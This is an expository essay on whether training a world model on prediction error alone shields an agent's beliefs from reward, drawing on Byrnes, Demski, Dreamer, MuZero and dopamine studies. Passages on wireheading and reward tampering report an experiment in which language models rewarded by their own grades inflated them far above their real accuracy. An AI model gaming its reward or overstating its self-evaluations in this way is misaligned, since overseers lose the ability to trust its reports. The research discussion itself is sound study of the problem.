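# Whether self-supervised predictive learning shields an agent's beliefs from reward-driven distortion

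## Beliefs, rewards and the parts of a learning agent

Self-supervised predictive learning trains a model to predict incoming data, then uses the data themselves to correct its predictions. For example, a program can predict tomorrow's temperature and then check the thermometer. In reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. An agent can use both, learning what the world is like from prediction and what to do from reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has made the fullest argument that this separation protects an agent's beliefs. If only prediction errors change those beliefs, a belief cannot grow stronger merely because it is pleasant to hold. It is less clear how far this protection extends, since reward still governs where the agent looks and what it thinks about.

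Friendship shows why beliefs might need protecting from reward. Most people enjoy believing that their friends think well of them, and the enjoyment depends on the belief, because nobody can sense a friend's opinion directly. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes someone who heard a confusing remark from an important person an hour ago and now realises it was a compliment. The reward arrives at the moment of realising, though nothing new has happened outside the person's head. Byrnes calls this kind of reward Approval Reward. If believing is enough to bring the reward, and learning agents repeat what brings reward, why doesn't everyone believe that all their friends admire them?

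### A few seconds at a dinner table

Mira has made lentil soup with a lot of cumin for her friend Tom. As he lifts the spoon, she expects him to smile. That expectation comes from her world model, the learned part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what comes next. The contents of this model are her beliefs, including that Tom likes cumin.

Tom winces. The difference between what the model predicted and what happened is a prediction error. Learning from this error changes the model, so Mira will be less sure of a smile next time.

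The wince also affects Mira through reward, which here means a signal inside the agent that reinforces the thoughts and actions preceding it. Byrnes points out that an object such as cheese is not itself a reward, though eating it will probably set off reward signals in a hungry mouse. Mira was looking forward to some approval and did not get it. The gap between the reward she received and the reward she expected is a reward prediction error. It changes her value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a state, a plan or a thought will lead to, so making this soup for Tom again now seems a worse idea than it did.

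Then she has to act. Her policy is the part of her that selects actions, including inner ones such as directing her attention. She can ask Tom whether the soup is too strong, look down at her own bowl, or think about the bread, which he praised.

Tom's wince produced two prediction errors. The error about his face changed Mira's belief about Tom and cumin, and the absence of the pleasure she expected made her plan less appealing. If she had been annoyed with Tom and had spiced the soup to spite him, the same wince would have pleased her and made the plan more appealing. Her belief about Tom and cumin should have been the same in both cases.

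### Actor, critic and model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of the world, learns from reward, and uses the model to make decisions. Byrnes uses the term loosely, and illustrates it with a ball in the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023). If someone expects a ball to bounce and it doesn't, he won't expect it to bounce next time, because the prediction error has updated his model. If he wants a bouncy ball, he will use the updated model and buy a different one. If he drops the ball on his foot to see what happens and it hurts, he probably won't do it again, which is reinforcement.

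Many such agents divide the reward-driven work between an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic learns, from the history of rewards, to judge whether something is a good idea, so it supplies the value function. In the standard textbook form, let V(s) be the critic's estimate for the present situation s, r the reward that arrives on the next step, and s′ the situation after that step. The reward prediction error is then

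δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The term γV(s′) is there because reward still to come counts as part of what the agent got. When δ is positive, things went better than the critic expected: the critic raises V(s), and the actor leans further toward what it just did. When δ is negative, both move the other way. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a blunt example. If you go to Lion Country and lions maul you, the part of your brain that proposed the trip ought to lose influence.

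The world model has its own error, x − x̂, which is the difference between the sensory data x that arrives and the model's prediction x̂. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error in later predictions. The error does not include the reward r.

When the agent plans, the model predicts what would follow from an action, the critic estimates how good that would be, and the actor chooses. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes adds that the agent cannot query its reward function about hypothetical cases. It can only find out what is rewarding through experience, as when someone expects a film to be boring the second time but enjoys it more than the first. The agent therefore plans using a learned guess about reward.

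Byrnes illustrates the arrangement with an agent who has a little demon in her head. The demon sees how much she desires something and how much reward she gets. If she had 10 points of desire for an outcome and it brings −5 points of reward, the demon lowers the desire. It understands nothing about the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as blaming whatever she was thinking about. In this design, the demon can change her desires but has no access to her beliefs about what the world contains.

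### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes thinks the human brain is an agent of this type, and he divides it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth and learns a model of the world over a lifetime. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is largely innate, changes little with experience, and issues rewards. It also does some rough sensory processing of its own. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem, detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives a sympathetic outside summary of Byrnes's view.

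An innate system of this kind must respond to situations it cannot represent. The essay gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires and feeling ashamed. A negative reward presumably causes the shame, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, let alone an admired one. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls thought assessors, solve this problem. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. Each takes in activity from the cortex and learns to predict one particular thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as raising goosebumps, starting tears or fleeing. Together they reduce a thought of any complexity to a list of simple scores that innate circuitry can respond to.

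Suppose that a week later Mira thinks of serving Tom the soup again. Her cortex forms the thought, within the limits of what she perceives and knows, and the assessors score it. Her hypothalamus and brainstem combine the scores with signals from the body, such as hunger or pain, to produce what Byrnes calls valence, a running signal of how good or bad the current thought is. If valence is positive, the thought persists and may turn into action. If it is negative, the cortex replaces the thought with another. Valence acts partly as a reward and partly as a value function, and it differs from pleasure. For example, a cold person climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence.

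This picture also explains how a belief can bring reward. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward comes entirely from outside the agent's beliefs, but in Byrnes's model of the brain it comes partly from inside them. His example is the idea of eating a salty cracker. A learned assessor predicts salt, and the brainstem, which gets information about salt levels directly from the body, rewards the idea if the body is short of salt. No belief can alter the body's need, but the accuracy of the salt prediction depends on what the agent has learned about crackers.

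All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes concedes that even the general claim that the brain does model-based reinforcement learning is "somewhat controversial", though he thinks it shouldn't be. The Asterisk essay calls his theory "far from validated in its details" and then lists findings that fit it. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions contain detailed evolved instructions and the cortex learns. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which looks like an old and simple version of many separate assessors. These findings support the broad division but leave open whether the cortex learns its beliefs from prediction error alone.

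### What evolution does and what reward does

Reward changes an individual brain within one lifetime, far faster than natural selection changes which brains exist. The two are easy to confuse because both favour what works. On Byrnes's account, selection supplied the reward circuits, the learning rules and the general architecture, but each person learns the world model from scratch.

The brain rewards intermediate goals rather than evolution's ultimate ends, survival and reproduction. According to the Asterisk essay, a reward for either would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead built in rewards for food and warmth, and also for play and exploration, which benefit the animal only later.

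A flattering belief could therefore have an evolutionary cause without reward having produced it. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel hold that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, because someone who believes his own falsehood shows none of the signs of lying and carries none of the mental load. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception* (2006) records complaints that little data supports this. Byrnes thinks it is probably true "on the margin". Even if it were wholly true, it would mean only that evolution had also distorted the world model by another route, which would not refute a claim about what reward does to that model during a lifetime.

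### Wishful thinking, motivated reasoning and wireheading

Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly because one would like it to be true. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of a person who keeps opening his wallet all day, expecting each time to find it full of cash. People don't do this, which Byrnes takes as a sign that brains have an effective, if imperfect, defence against wishful thinking.

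Motivated reasoning means searching for, weighing or dropping evidence and arguments according to the conclusion one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although most of the evidence she has suggests otherwise. Allison misreads the signs because she wants the belief to be true or fears that it is false. The man with the wallet, by contrast, would need to ignore what he can see rather than misinterpret it.

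Wireheading is getting reward by tampering with the process that computes it instead of achieving what that process was meant to track. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes discusses an example from the AI researcher Abram Demski in which an agent built to maximise the output of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, edits the formula so that it gives a high score. The agent doesn't need any false beliefs to do this, and it may know exactly what it has done and what state the world is in.

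These ideas overlap in the puzzle about friendship. If Mira's reward depends partly on her belief that Tom likes her cooking, and she could set that belief at will, the result would be wishful thinking. It would also be a kind of wireheading, because she would get the reward for pleasing a friend without having pleased him.

### Direct and indirect distortion

Reward could corrupt a belief in two ways. The first is direct distortion, in which reward changes a belief by acting on the world model's own learning rule. Byrnes described it in an early post, *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, parts of which he has since revised. If looking at beautiful ocean scenes were rewarding, and reward trained the visual system, the system would drift toward interpreting whatever was in front of it as a beautiful ocean scene.

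In a reply to a critic under the post, Byrnes stated the conditions more exactly. The failure arises when the reward depends partly on the world model's output and training also adjusts the world model to increase reward. A program learning an Atari game avoids this because its reward comes from the game's score, which its beliefs cannot alter. A child, by contrast, finds a row of A+ grades on a report card rewarding, but only the child's learned model can read the card. If that model learned from the reward, it would be pushed toward reading A+ whatever the card said. Byrnes came to prefer this example to the ocean one because he suspects that the brainstem judges scenery by innate rules, without using learned beliefs.

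Indirect distortion is a change in a belief caused by reward acting on what the model observes, processes or is asked. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He cannot will himself to believe it without evidence, but he can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world model then learns from those stories in the ordinary way, and he comes to sincerely believe it. The learning rule works correctly throughout, but he selected the data to support the belief he wanted.

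Allison's wish might change what a teacher's letter seems to her to say, or it might only change which sentences she dwells on and how soon she puts the letter away. Everyday descriptions of motivated reasoning rarely make clear which of these happened. Byrnes's account of motivated reasoning relies on the second.

An experiment could in principle distinguish direct from indirect distortion by comparing two agents with the same model and learning rule. Both would receive identical data, including feelings, attend to the same things and think the same thoughts about them, but reward would favour different beliefs in each. If their beliefs still diverged, reward would have acted on the learning rule, and the distortion would be direct. If their beliefs diverged only when the agents were free to look and think as they pleased, it would be indirect. For example, the distortion is indirect if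 Mira misses Tom's wince because she glances down at her bowl, and direct if she looks at his face with full attention and sees a smile. Attention is hard to hold constant in a real experiment because people and animals look harder at what they find rewarding.

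## The argument for training beliefs on prediction error alone

*Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) uses a story to explain why reward should not train beliefs. In the story, a deity tries to improve the human brain by giving all of it a single learning rule: whenever something really bad happens, adjust the synapses to make it less likely in similar situations. The deity finds the adjustments with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which calculates how much each connection contributed to a result and which way to change it.

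The deity tries the new design on a man named Ned, who goes camping in the outback. A scuttling noise wakes him in the night, and he looks up to see an enormous spider racing toward him. The rule then changes his brain so that camping in the outback appeals to him less, which is what the deity wanted. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he next hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a certain moving black shape as a spider.

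Each of these changes makes the fright rarer, which is the rule's only standard. Ned's fright begins when his brain registers a spider, so failing to register one prevents the fright as well as staying at home does. The change to his vision is direct distortion. The closed eyes are a different problem, because opening them is an action, and reward is supposed to train actions. A design that kept reward out of Ned's visual system entirely might still leave him lying there with his eyes shut.

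The post's title is a reply to "Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) summarises that paper as holding that maximising reward is sufficient to underpin all intelligence, natural and artificial. Byrnes objects to the idea of one reward signal training everything, and birdsong is his second example. The part of a bird's brain that controls its song should get more reward the better the song sounds. But the bird also has to choose between practising and looking for food, and it needs more practice the worse it sings, so the choice to practise should get more reward when the song sounds worse. He says the two brain areas evolved to receive different signals for this reason. He adds that Silver and his co-authors might call a system with many such parts a sophisticated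 kind of reinforcement learning, in which case he would have little disagreement with them.

### Demski's two subsystems

Byrnes attributes the remedy for Ned's problem to Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). Credit assignment means using feedback on performance to improve it. This is easy for prediction because the outcome shows which way to correct the model. If a model gave rain a 20% chance and it rained, it should have given rain a higher chance. Demski says predictive learning gets its gradients, the directions in which to improve, "for free". Learning to act is harder because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and the agent never sees what its other options would have brought.

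Demski splits the agent into two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem learns to make predictions, including predictions of future reward. The instrumental subsystem learns to act, using those predictions to judge whether an action made things better or worse. The critic belongs to the epistemic subsystem because, although it learns from reward, it learns to forecast reward correctly.

Demski calls the epistemic subsystem "incorruptible" because the instrumental subsystem has nothing else to learn from. He had seen the results of lacking such protection in classifier systems, which John Holland began to study in the 1970s. In these programs, small procedures paid one another in a virtual currency for useful work, and some accumulated currency by activating useful procedures while contributing nothing themselves. Byrnes gives a similar reason why the brainstem and hypothalamus should learn so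 little. If they learned to maximise the rewards they issue, they could simply issue more.

Demski dislikes his own solution because an agent that asks both how to maximise utility and how to maximise accuracy seems to him like two agents, and he wanted one. This doesn't bother Byrnes, who writes that if he could rewire his own brain, he would leave his low-level sensory processing alone because he wants to understand the world accurately. Demski's practical objection is harder to answer. An agent with limited time should focus on predicting things that matter, but what matters depends on what it wants, and the two questions are kept separate to stop its wants from influencing its predictions.

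### What a reward term does to a belief

A small calculation shows the size of the distortion. Suppose that Tom smiles at a fraction f = 0.3 of the dishes Mira serves him and winces at the rest, and that her model predicts a smile with probability q. A common way to score such predictions is to give the model ln q when he smiles and ln(1 − q) when he winces. Both numbers are negative, and confident mistakes cost the most. The average score is

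f ln q + (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

Now suppose that expecting a smile is pleasant in proportion to q, and that training adjusts the model to increase this pleasure as well as the score. If λ is the weight on pleasure, training maximises

f ln q + (1 − f) ln(1 − q) + λq

At the maximum, the slope with respect to q is zero:

f/q − (1 − f)/(1 − q) + λ = 0

Multiplying by q(1 − q) and rearranging gives

q − λq(1 − q) = f

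With λ = 0, q is 0.30, the true frequency of the man's smiles. With λ = 0.5 it is about 0.42, and with λ = 1 it is about 0.55, so Mira expects a smile more often than not. Training with λ = 1 raises q from 0.30 to 0.55 because the change adds about 0.25 in pleasure and lowers the model's predictive score by only about 0.13.

The slope equation also shows why removing the reward term restores the true frequency. Smiles push q up with force f/q, and winces push it down with force (1 − f)/(1 − q). These forces balance only when q equals f. The term λ adds an upward push at every meal, whatever Tom does. Without λ, q settles at f, so Mira arrives at 0.30 whether she enjoys Tom's smiles, dreads them or doesn't care.

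More evidence would not correct her belief if the pleasure counted at every dinner, and q would still be 0.55 after ten thousand dinners. If the pleasure counted only once, its effect would soon become negligible. Spread over a hundred dinners, a λ of 1 becomes 0.01 per dinner, and q falls to about 0.302.

Engineers sometimes add a fading reward term of this kind on purpose. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) builds on a method that Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982. That method adds a term αJ to the model's total predictive score, where J is the best average reward the agent could earn if the model were true. The weight α keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of observations, so its influence relative to the evidence shrinks towards zero.

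In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes offers everyday evidence that people have no large λ: a man's world model registers that the cash is missing from his wallet, however much he wants it to be there. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if his wallet is never full of cash, then f = 0, and the equation gives q = 0 for any λ up to 1. Yet a λ of 1 moves Mira's belief from 0.30 to 0.55. The wallet example therefore rules out a strong reward term but not a moderate one, which would distort beliefs most where the evidence is mixed, as it usually is about what friends think of us.

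### Could a better reward do the same job?

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that reward alone would eventually correct Ned's mistake, because an agent with enough experience has an incentive to learn to respond to a threat by changing its behaviour and not its interpretation of the world. The agent might get this wrong at first, but the reader thought it unfair to compare a beginner with a human who got the lesson from evolution. The objection has some merit, because if Ned stops recognising spiders, one may bite him, and the bite will hurt whatever he thinks caused it.

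Byrnes replied that he had meant cases in which the interpretation affects the reward, which makes them a version of wireheading. An agent cannot learn from reward that wireheading is bad, because wireheading by definition brings a very high reward. The protection therefore has to come from the agent's architecture, perhaps together with a well-chosen reward. The reader withdrew most of his objection, explaining that he had assumed a perfect reward signal from an external oracle.

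The reply seems right, but it covers only rewards that depend on beliefs. The pain of a bite doesn't depend on Ned's beliefs, so it can teach him to see better, whereas his fright at seeing a spider can't teach him this because it goes away if he doesn't see the spider.

Africa and Ting (2025) studied this problem in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one version the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but were rewarded for the measured quality of their answers.

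The effect was largest when the task was to summarise a news story in one sentence. When Llama's own grades set the reward, its reward soon reached about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which has clearer right answers, the gap under self-reward was only about 0.20.

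Africa and Ting also prove that reward could not have taught honest grading in this set-up. If a perfect grade is always available and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, then choosing the perfect grade now is better by at least 1 − r, however well the agent acts afterwards. Like Byrnes, they conclude that wireheading calls for a change of architecture, so that agents do not control their own reward. Because grades are reports, however, the experiment shows that reward inflated what the models reported, but not what happened to their beliefs.

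Protecting the learning rule may not be enough if an agent can tamper with its own model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines this danger in an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs, a design that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. An agent rewarded for believing that there are diamonds in a goal area could edit its model so that it believed there were more. But it has no reason to do this if it judges every plan by its present model and assumes that it will keep choosing actions by that model, because according to the present model the edit adds no diamonds. The paper's proof of this assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

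### Four conditions for the protection

For prediction to shield beliefs from reward altogether, four things have to be true of the agent.

1. Only prediction error changes the world model. Some machines break this condition outright (for example, *Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes an agent whose belief module trains partly on whether the agent completes its task), and brains may meet it only in part.
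2. Desire does not select or weight the data, or else the model corrects for it. If Mira looks away from half of Tom's winces, a faultless learning rule will take her to 0.46. A model that took account of her habit could count each wince she sees twice and get back to 0.30.
3. The inputs do not carry the agent's own evaluations as if they were neutral facts. Byrnes thinks that valence reaches the world model as one more sense, like hunger or pain. Mira's fondness for Tom would then be part of her data about him, along with the look on his face.
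4. Nothing searches or filters the model's answers for pleasing ones. If Mira considers twenty recipes and picks the one her model rates most likely to please Tom, she has probably picked one that it overrates.

The case of Ned supports only the condition about prediction error. An agent could meet that condition but fail all the others, and reward would then distort its beliefs indirectly. Byrnes claims only that beliefs are "not necessarily updated in the direction that would increase RL reward signals".

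### Undistorted beliefs can still be wrong

Even if Mira met all four conditions, she could be wrong about Tom. Her model learns to predict what she will see, so the calculation gives her the right frequency of smiles, but Tom may smile out of politeness. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that training a model to predict observations favors representing a fact only if some possible future observation would reveal it. If nothing Tom does will ever show what he really thinks of the soup, prediction error cannot correct Mira's belief about his opinion.

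Taking reward out of a judgement doesn't by itself make the judgement accurate. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades had no effect on reward. Nothing in that version trained the grades to match the results. Byrnes's design includes such training, and its protection depends on that training as much as on keeping reward out.

Even if its beliefs are trained on prediction error alone, an agent that always does what its model rates best can stay wrong about the actions it doesn't take. Suppose Mira tries two cafés and happens to get a bad meal at the better one. From then on she goes to the other and gets to know it well, but her low opinion of the better café never changes because she never goes back. If she had overrated a café instead, she would have kept going and discovered her mistake.

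Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) give the general form of this result in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that fits its model to the data and always acts on the best fit ends up with correct predictions for the actions it keeps taking. The best reward available under its model can be lower than the best actually available, but never higher. Combining pure prediction with reward-seeking action therefore makes such an agent too pessimistic, if anything, rather than prone to wishful thinking. Kumar and Becker designed their reward term to counteract this pessimism. A little optimism sends the agent back to options it has written off, and because the optimism fades relative to the evidence, the agent still learns to predict the results of its actions. Its long-run average reward is the best available.

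Acting on a false belief sometimes produces exactly the evidence that the belief predicts. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents revise their beliefs about causes, shows that an agent can then remain deluded forever. In its example, a people called the Aitions pray every morning. The sun rises, and they conclude that their model of the world must be correct because it predicted the sunrise. If they believe that praying makes the sun rise, they would have to skip a morning's prayer to find out that it doesn't.

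## How separate the training is in machines and in brains

Byrnes's argument depends on a world model that only prediction error can change. In a machine, anyone can check this by reading the loss, the formula that training minimises. In some agents the loss contains no reward, while in others training favours a model that predicts success. Nobody can read a brain's loss, so neuroscientists have to switch neurons on and off, or move the food, and see what the animal learns.

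### Predicting observations only

In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA turns each video frame into an embedding, a short list of numbers that should capture what matters in the frame, and predicts the next embedding rather than every pixel of the next frame. This makes planning faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, the JEPA model V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates pixels.

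A recent model of this type has an especially simple loss. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it on recordings of camera images and actions, with no rewards and no description of any task. If z is the embedding of the next frame and ẑ is the model's prediction of it, the loss is

‖ẑ − z‖² + w · (penalty for bunched embeddings)

where w sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because prediction error alone would ruin the model. The same network produces both the material for the prediction and the answer that training checks it against, so it could reach zero error by giving every frame the same embedding. Researchers call this collapse. It resembles Ned's failure to see the spider, since the error disappears because the model has stopped telling things apart, but here reward plays no part. Data can correct a model only if the model cannot redefine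 the data.

The agent gets a goal only after training. A user supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a block in its target position, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome has an embedding close to the picture's. The model stays fixed during the search, so changing the goal cannot change what it predicts for a given action. On the block-pushing task, the agent had an 18% higher success rate than an earlier JEPA that also learned directly from pixels.

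This is the closest machines come to the condition Byrnes's argument requires, but it may make them less competent. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the planning performance of earlier JEPA models as "promising yet still limited" and uses value to guide planning.

### Predicting reward as well

Dreamer is a series of agents that practise inside a learned world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version. At each step its model predicts the observation x, the reward r and a flag c that records whether the episode continues. The main part of its loss is

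−ln p(x) − ln p(r) − ln p(c)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Two further terms train the model's internal states to be predictable from earlier ones. Training adjusts all the parts of the model together, so a mistake about reward can change how the model represents everything else.

Training a model to predict reward doesn't introduce wishful thinking, because the loss penalises overestimates as much as underestimates. Suppose Mira gets r units of enjoyment from a dinner with Tom, 3 on average, and her model predicts r̂ units. With the simple loss (r̂ − r)², the best prediction is 3, and predicting 4 is as bad as predicting 2. If training also favoured higher predictions, with the loss (r̂ − r)² − λr̂, the best prediction would be 3 + λ/2, so her model would overestimate her enjoyment.

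Learning to predict reward affects which details a model represents. If Mira's model has limited capacity, and her enjoyment depends on Tom's frown but not on his shirt, errors in predicting her enjoyment will train the model to represent the frown precisely and the shirt vaguely. Her model of the evening will be less complete as a result, but it won't be more flattering.

Hafner and colleagues tested how much Dreamer depends on this influence. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the errors about reward and value or the errors about observations from shaping the model's representations. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the observation errors, whereas many earlier agents had relied mostly on the reward and value errors.

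*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which separates the training further. Its world model first learns from video, without rewards. It then learns to predict actions and rewards for particular tasks while continuing to predict video. Finally, the agent practises in scenarios the world model generates. In this stage, reinforcement learning changes only the policy and the value function, while the large network that contains the world model stays frozen. Trained on recorded play alone, the agent obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

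Dreamer 4 also keeps the agent's task from directly influencing its predictions. The part of the network that is given the task receives information from the part that represents the world, but not the other way round. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial because the model should predict the future from the agent's actions, not its goal.

The danger they describe does not require a reward term. Skilled players who want a diamond often get one, so a model that could see the player's goal might learn to expect diamonds whenever a player wants them. It would have learned a kind of wishful thinking from prediction alone. Mira would likewise expect a smile when she wants to please Tom and a wince when she wants to annoy him, even if she serves the same soup.

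Dreamer 4 freezes its world model during imagined practice. Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole network instead brought only small additional benefits, and they had to keep the prediction losses running to preserve what the network had learned. A frozen model is less suitable for an agent that must keep learning about the world, as people do.

### Predicting only reward, value and policy

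MuZero does not learn to predict observations at all. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. For each step that the model imagines, its loss adds up three errors:

error(û, u) + error(v̂, z) + error(p̂, π)

Here u is the reward received, z is an estimate of the total reward to come, and π is the policy that a search through possible moves produces. The symbols with hats are the model's predictions of these quantities. The loss also includes a small penalty on the size of the network's weights.

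The model therefore doesn't need to represent the board or the screen as it really is. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent "the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". The agent matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) showed in *Proper Value Equivalence* which errors such a model can make without harm. If part of the world, such as the background of an image, has no effect on reward, a model can predict anything about it and still assign the correct value to every policy. They proved that the best policy according to any model with correct values is also the best policy in the real environment. Mira's model could wrongly predict that the tablecloth will turn green, and she would still choose the right soup.

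*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as correct about value even when it is wrong about observations. Reward contributes to these mistakes because it determines what the model has to get right. But the mistakes need not be optimistic. If MuZero predicts a win and loses, training corrects the prediction, even though a win would have earned more reward.

Predicting reward is safest when the reward comes from outside the agent. In Atari games, though, the estimate z combines several real rewards with a value from MuZero's own search, which favours moves that look good. An overestimate can therefore enter the model's training target until later rewards correct it.

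MuZero's values are also unreliable when play departs from its usual moves. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of two simple control games and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The agents' models predicted rewards almost perfectly over short horizons, but their errors grew over longer ones and were largest for sequences of moves that the agent was unlikely to make. When the search no longer favoured the agent's usual moves, planning with the model failed completely in two of the three games.

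He and colleagues measured the size of these errors but not their direction, so their results don't show that MuZero is too optimistic. A planner that looks for the highest prediction may well pick overestimates, but that is a fault in how the agent uses its model and would arise even with an unbiased loss.

### Training the model for return

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, deliberately train the world model to increase reward. Their reason is that the most accurate model does not always produce the best behaviour, since even a small error can do great damage in a critical situation. They therefore train the model and the policy on the same objective. For each transition, training adjusts the model to increase

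V(s′) + ln[C/(1 − C)]

where s′ is the next situation that the model predicts, V(s′) is its value, and C is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the transition came from the real world. The model scores well by predicting futures that look real, but also by predicting futures that are good. This is the kind of pleasure term that distorted Mira's belief about Tom.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove what the ideal model would be under a simple version of this objective. If p(τ) is the true probability of a course of events τ, and R(τ) is the total reward it brings, the ideal model gives τ a probability proportional to

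p(τ) × R(τ)

Suppose Tom smiles at 30% of Mira's dishes, and a smile brings her a reward of 2 and a wince a reward of 1. The ideal model predicts a smile with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. More dinners would not correct this, just as they would not correct the effect of a pleasure term that counts at every meal.

The experiments produced distortions of this kind. In one, an agent crossed a ten-by-ten grid in which random slips were equally likely in every direction, but its model predicted that slips would tend to carry it toward the goal. In a simulated robot task, the model predicted that a puck would move toward the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. The puck's real movements involved no chance, so the ideal model would have predicted them exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limited capacity, which makes a predictable world look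 random.

The agents learned their tasks despite these false beliefs. The agent on the grid learned faster than a standard method that had the correct model, perhaps because optimism helped it explore. The full method also penalizes the policy for relying on unrealistic transitions, which keeps the objective from overstating the true return. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped this penalty when training the policy on the robot tasks because it discouraged exploration. The agent still roughly matched a leading method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks.

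Byrnes is right that training a model for reward can make it represent things that aren't there, but an agent using that model may still act well. Whether the distortion matters depends partly on what the model is for, and this one is unsuitable for predicting where the puck will go.

### Dopamine and neutral events

Dopamine is the best-known carrier of reward prediction errors in the brain. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when an animal gets an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Several experiments have found that dopamine also plays a part in learning about neutral events. If the cortex learned from sensory prediction error alone, one might expect dopamine to train only desires and actions.

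In 2017 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues gave rats flavoured milk and sometimes switched between two flavours that the rats liked equally. The rats' dopamine neurons responded to the switch. NIDA's *hot off the press january 2018* (2018), a research summary from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, describes errors about value as "a special case of a more general error signal". *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) used a variant of the task and found that the combined activity of these neurons carries information about which flavour the rat had wrongly expected. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* reports similar responses in humans to changes that did not affect value.

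These recordings show that dopamine neurons respond to sensory surprises, but not that the responses cause learning. Another experiment tested whether they do by activating the neurons with light. Rats first learned that cue A came before cue X, without any food. They then received A together with a new cue, C, again followed by X. Rats normally learn little about C because A already predicts X, so there is no prediction error to learn from. But when the experimenters activated dopamine neurons for two seconds as X began, the rats learned that C came before X.

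To find this out, the experimenters later taught the rats that X meant sugar pellets. The rats then went to the food cup when they met C alone, although C had never come with food. When the experimenters made the pellets nauseating for some of the rats, those rats responded less to C. This suggests that C made the rats expect those particular pellets and had not simply become attractive. In a second experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons between two neutral cues impaired the rats' learning of the link between them.

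*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports a test that separates learning about events from learning that a cue is good. Rats that see two neutral cues together 48 times, instead of the usual 12, respond less to the first cue in a later food test. If dopamine added value to the cue, activating dopamine neurons should have increased the rats' responses, but it accelerated this decline. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, used a mild shock instead of food. They paired two neutral cues, then paired one of them with the shock. Rats given drugs that block dopamine receptors before the neutral pairings learned less about the link between the cues.

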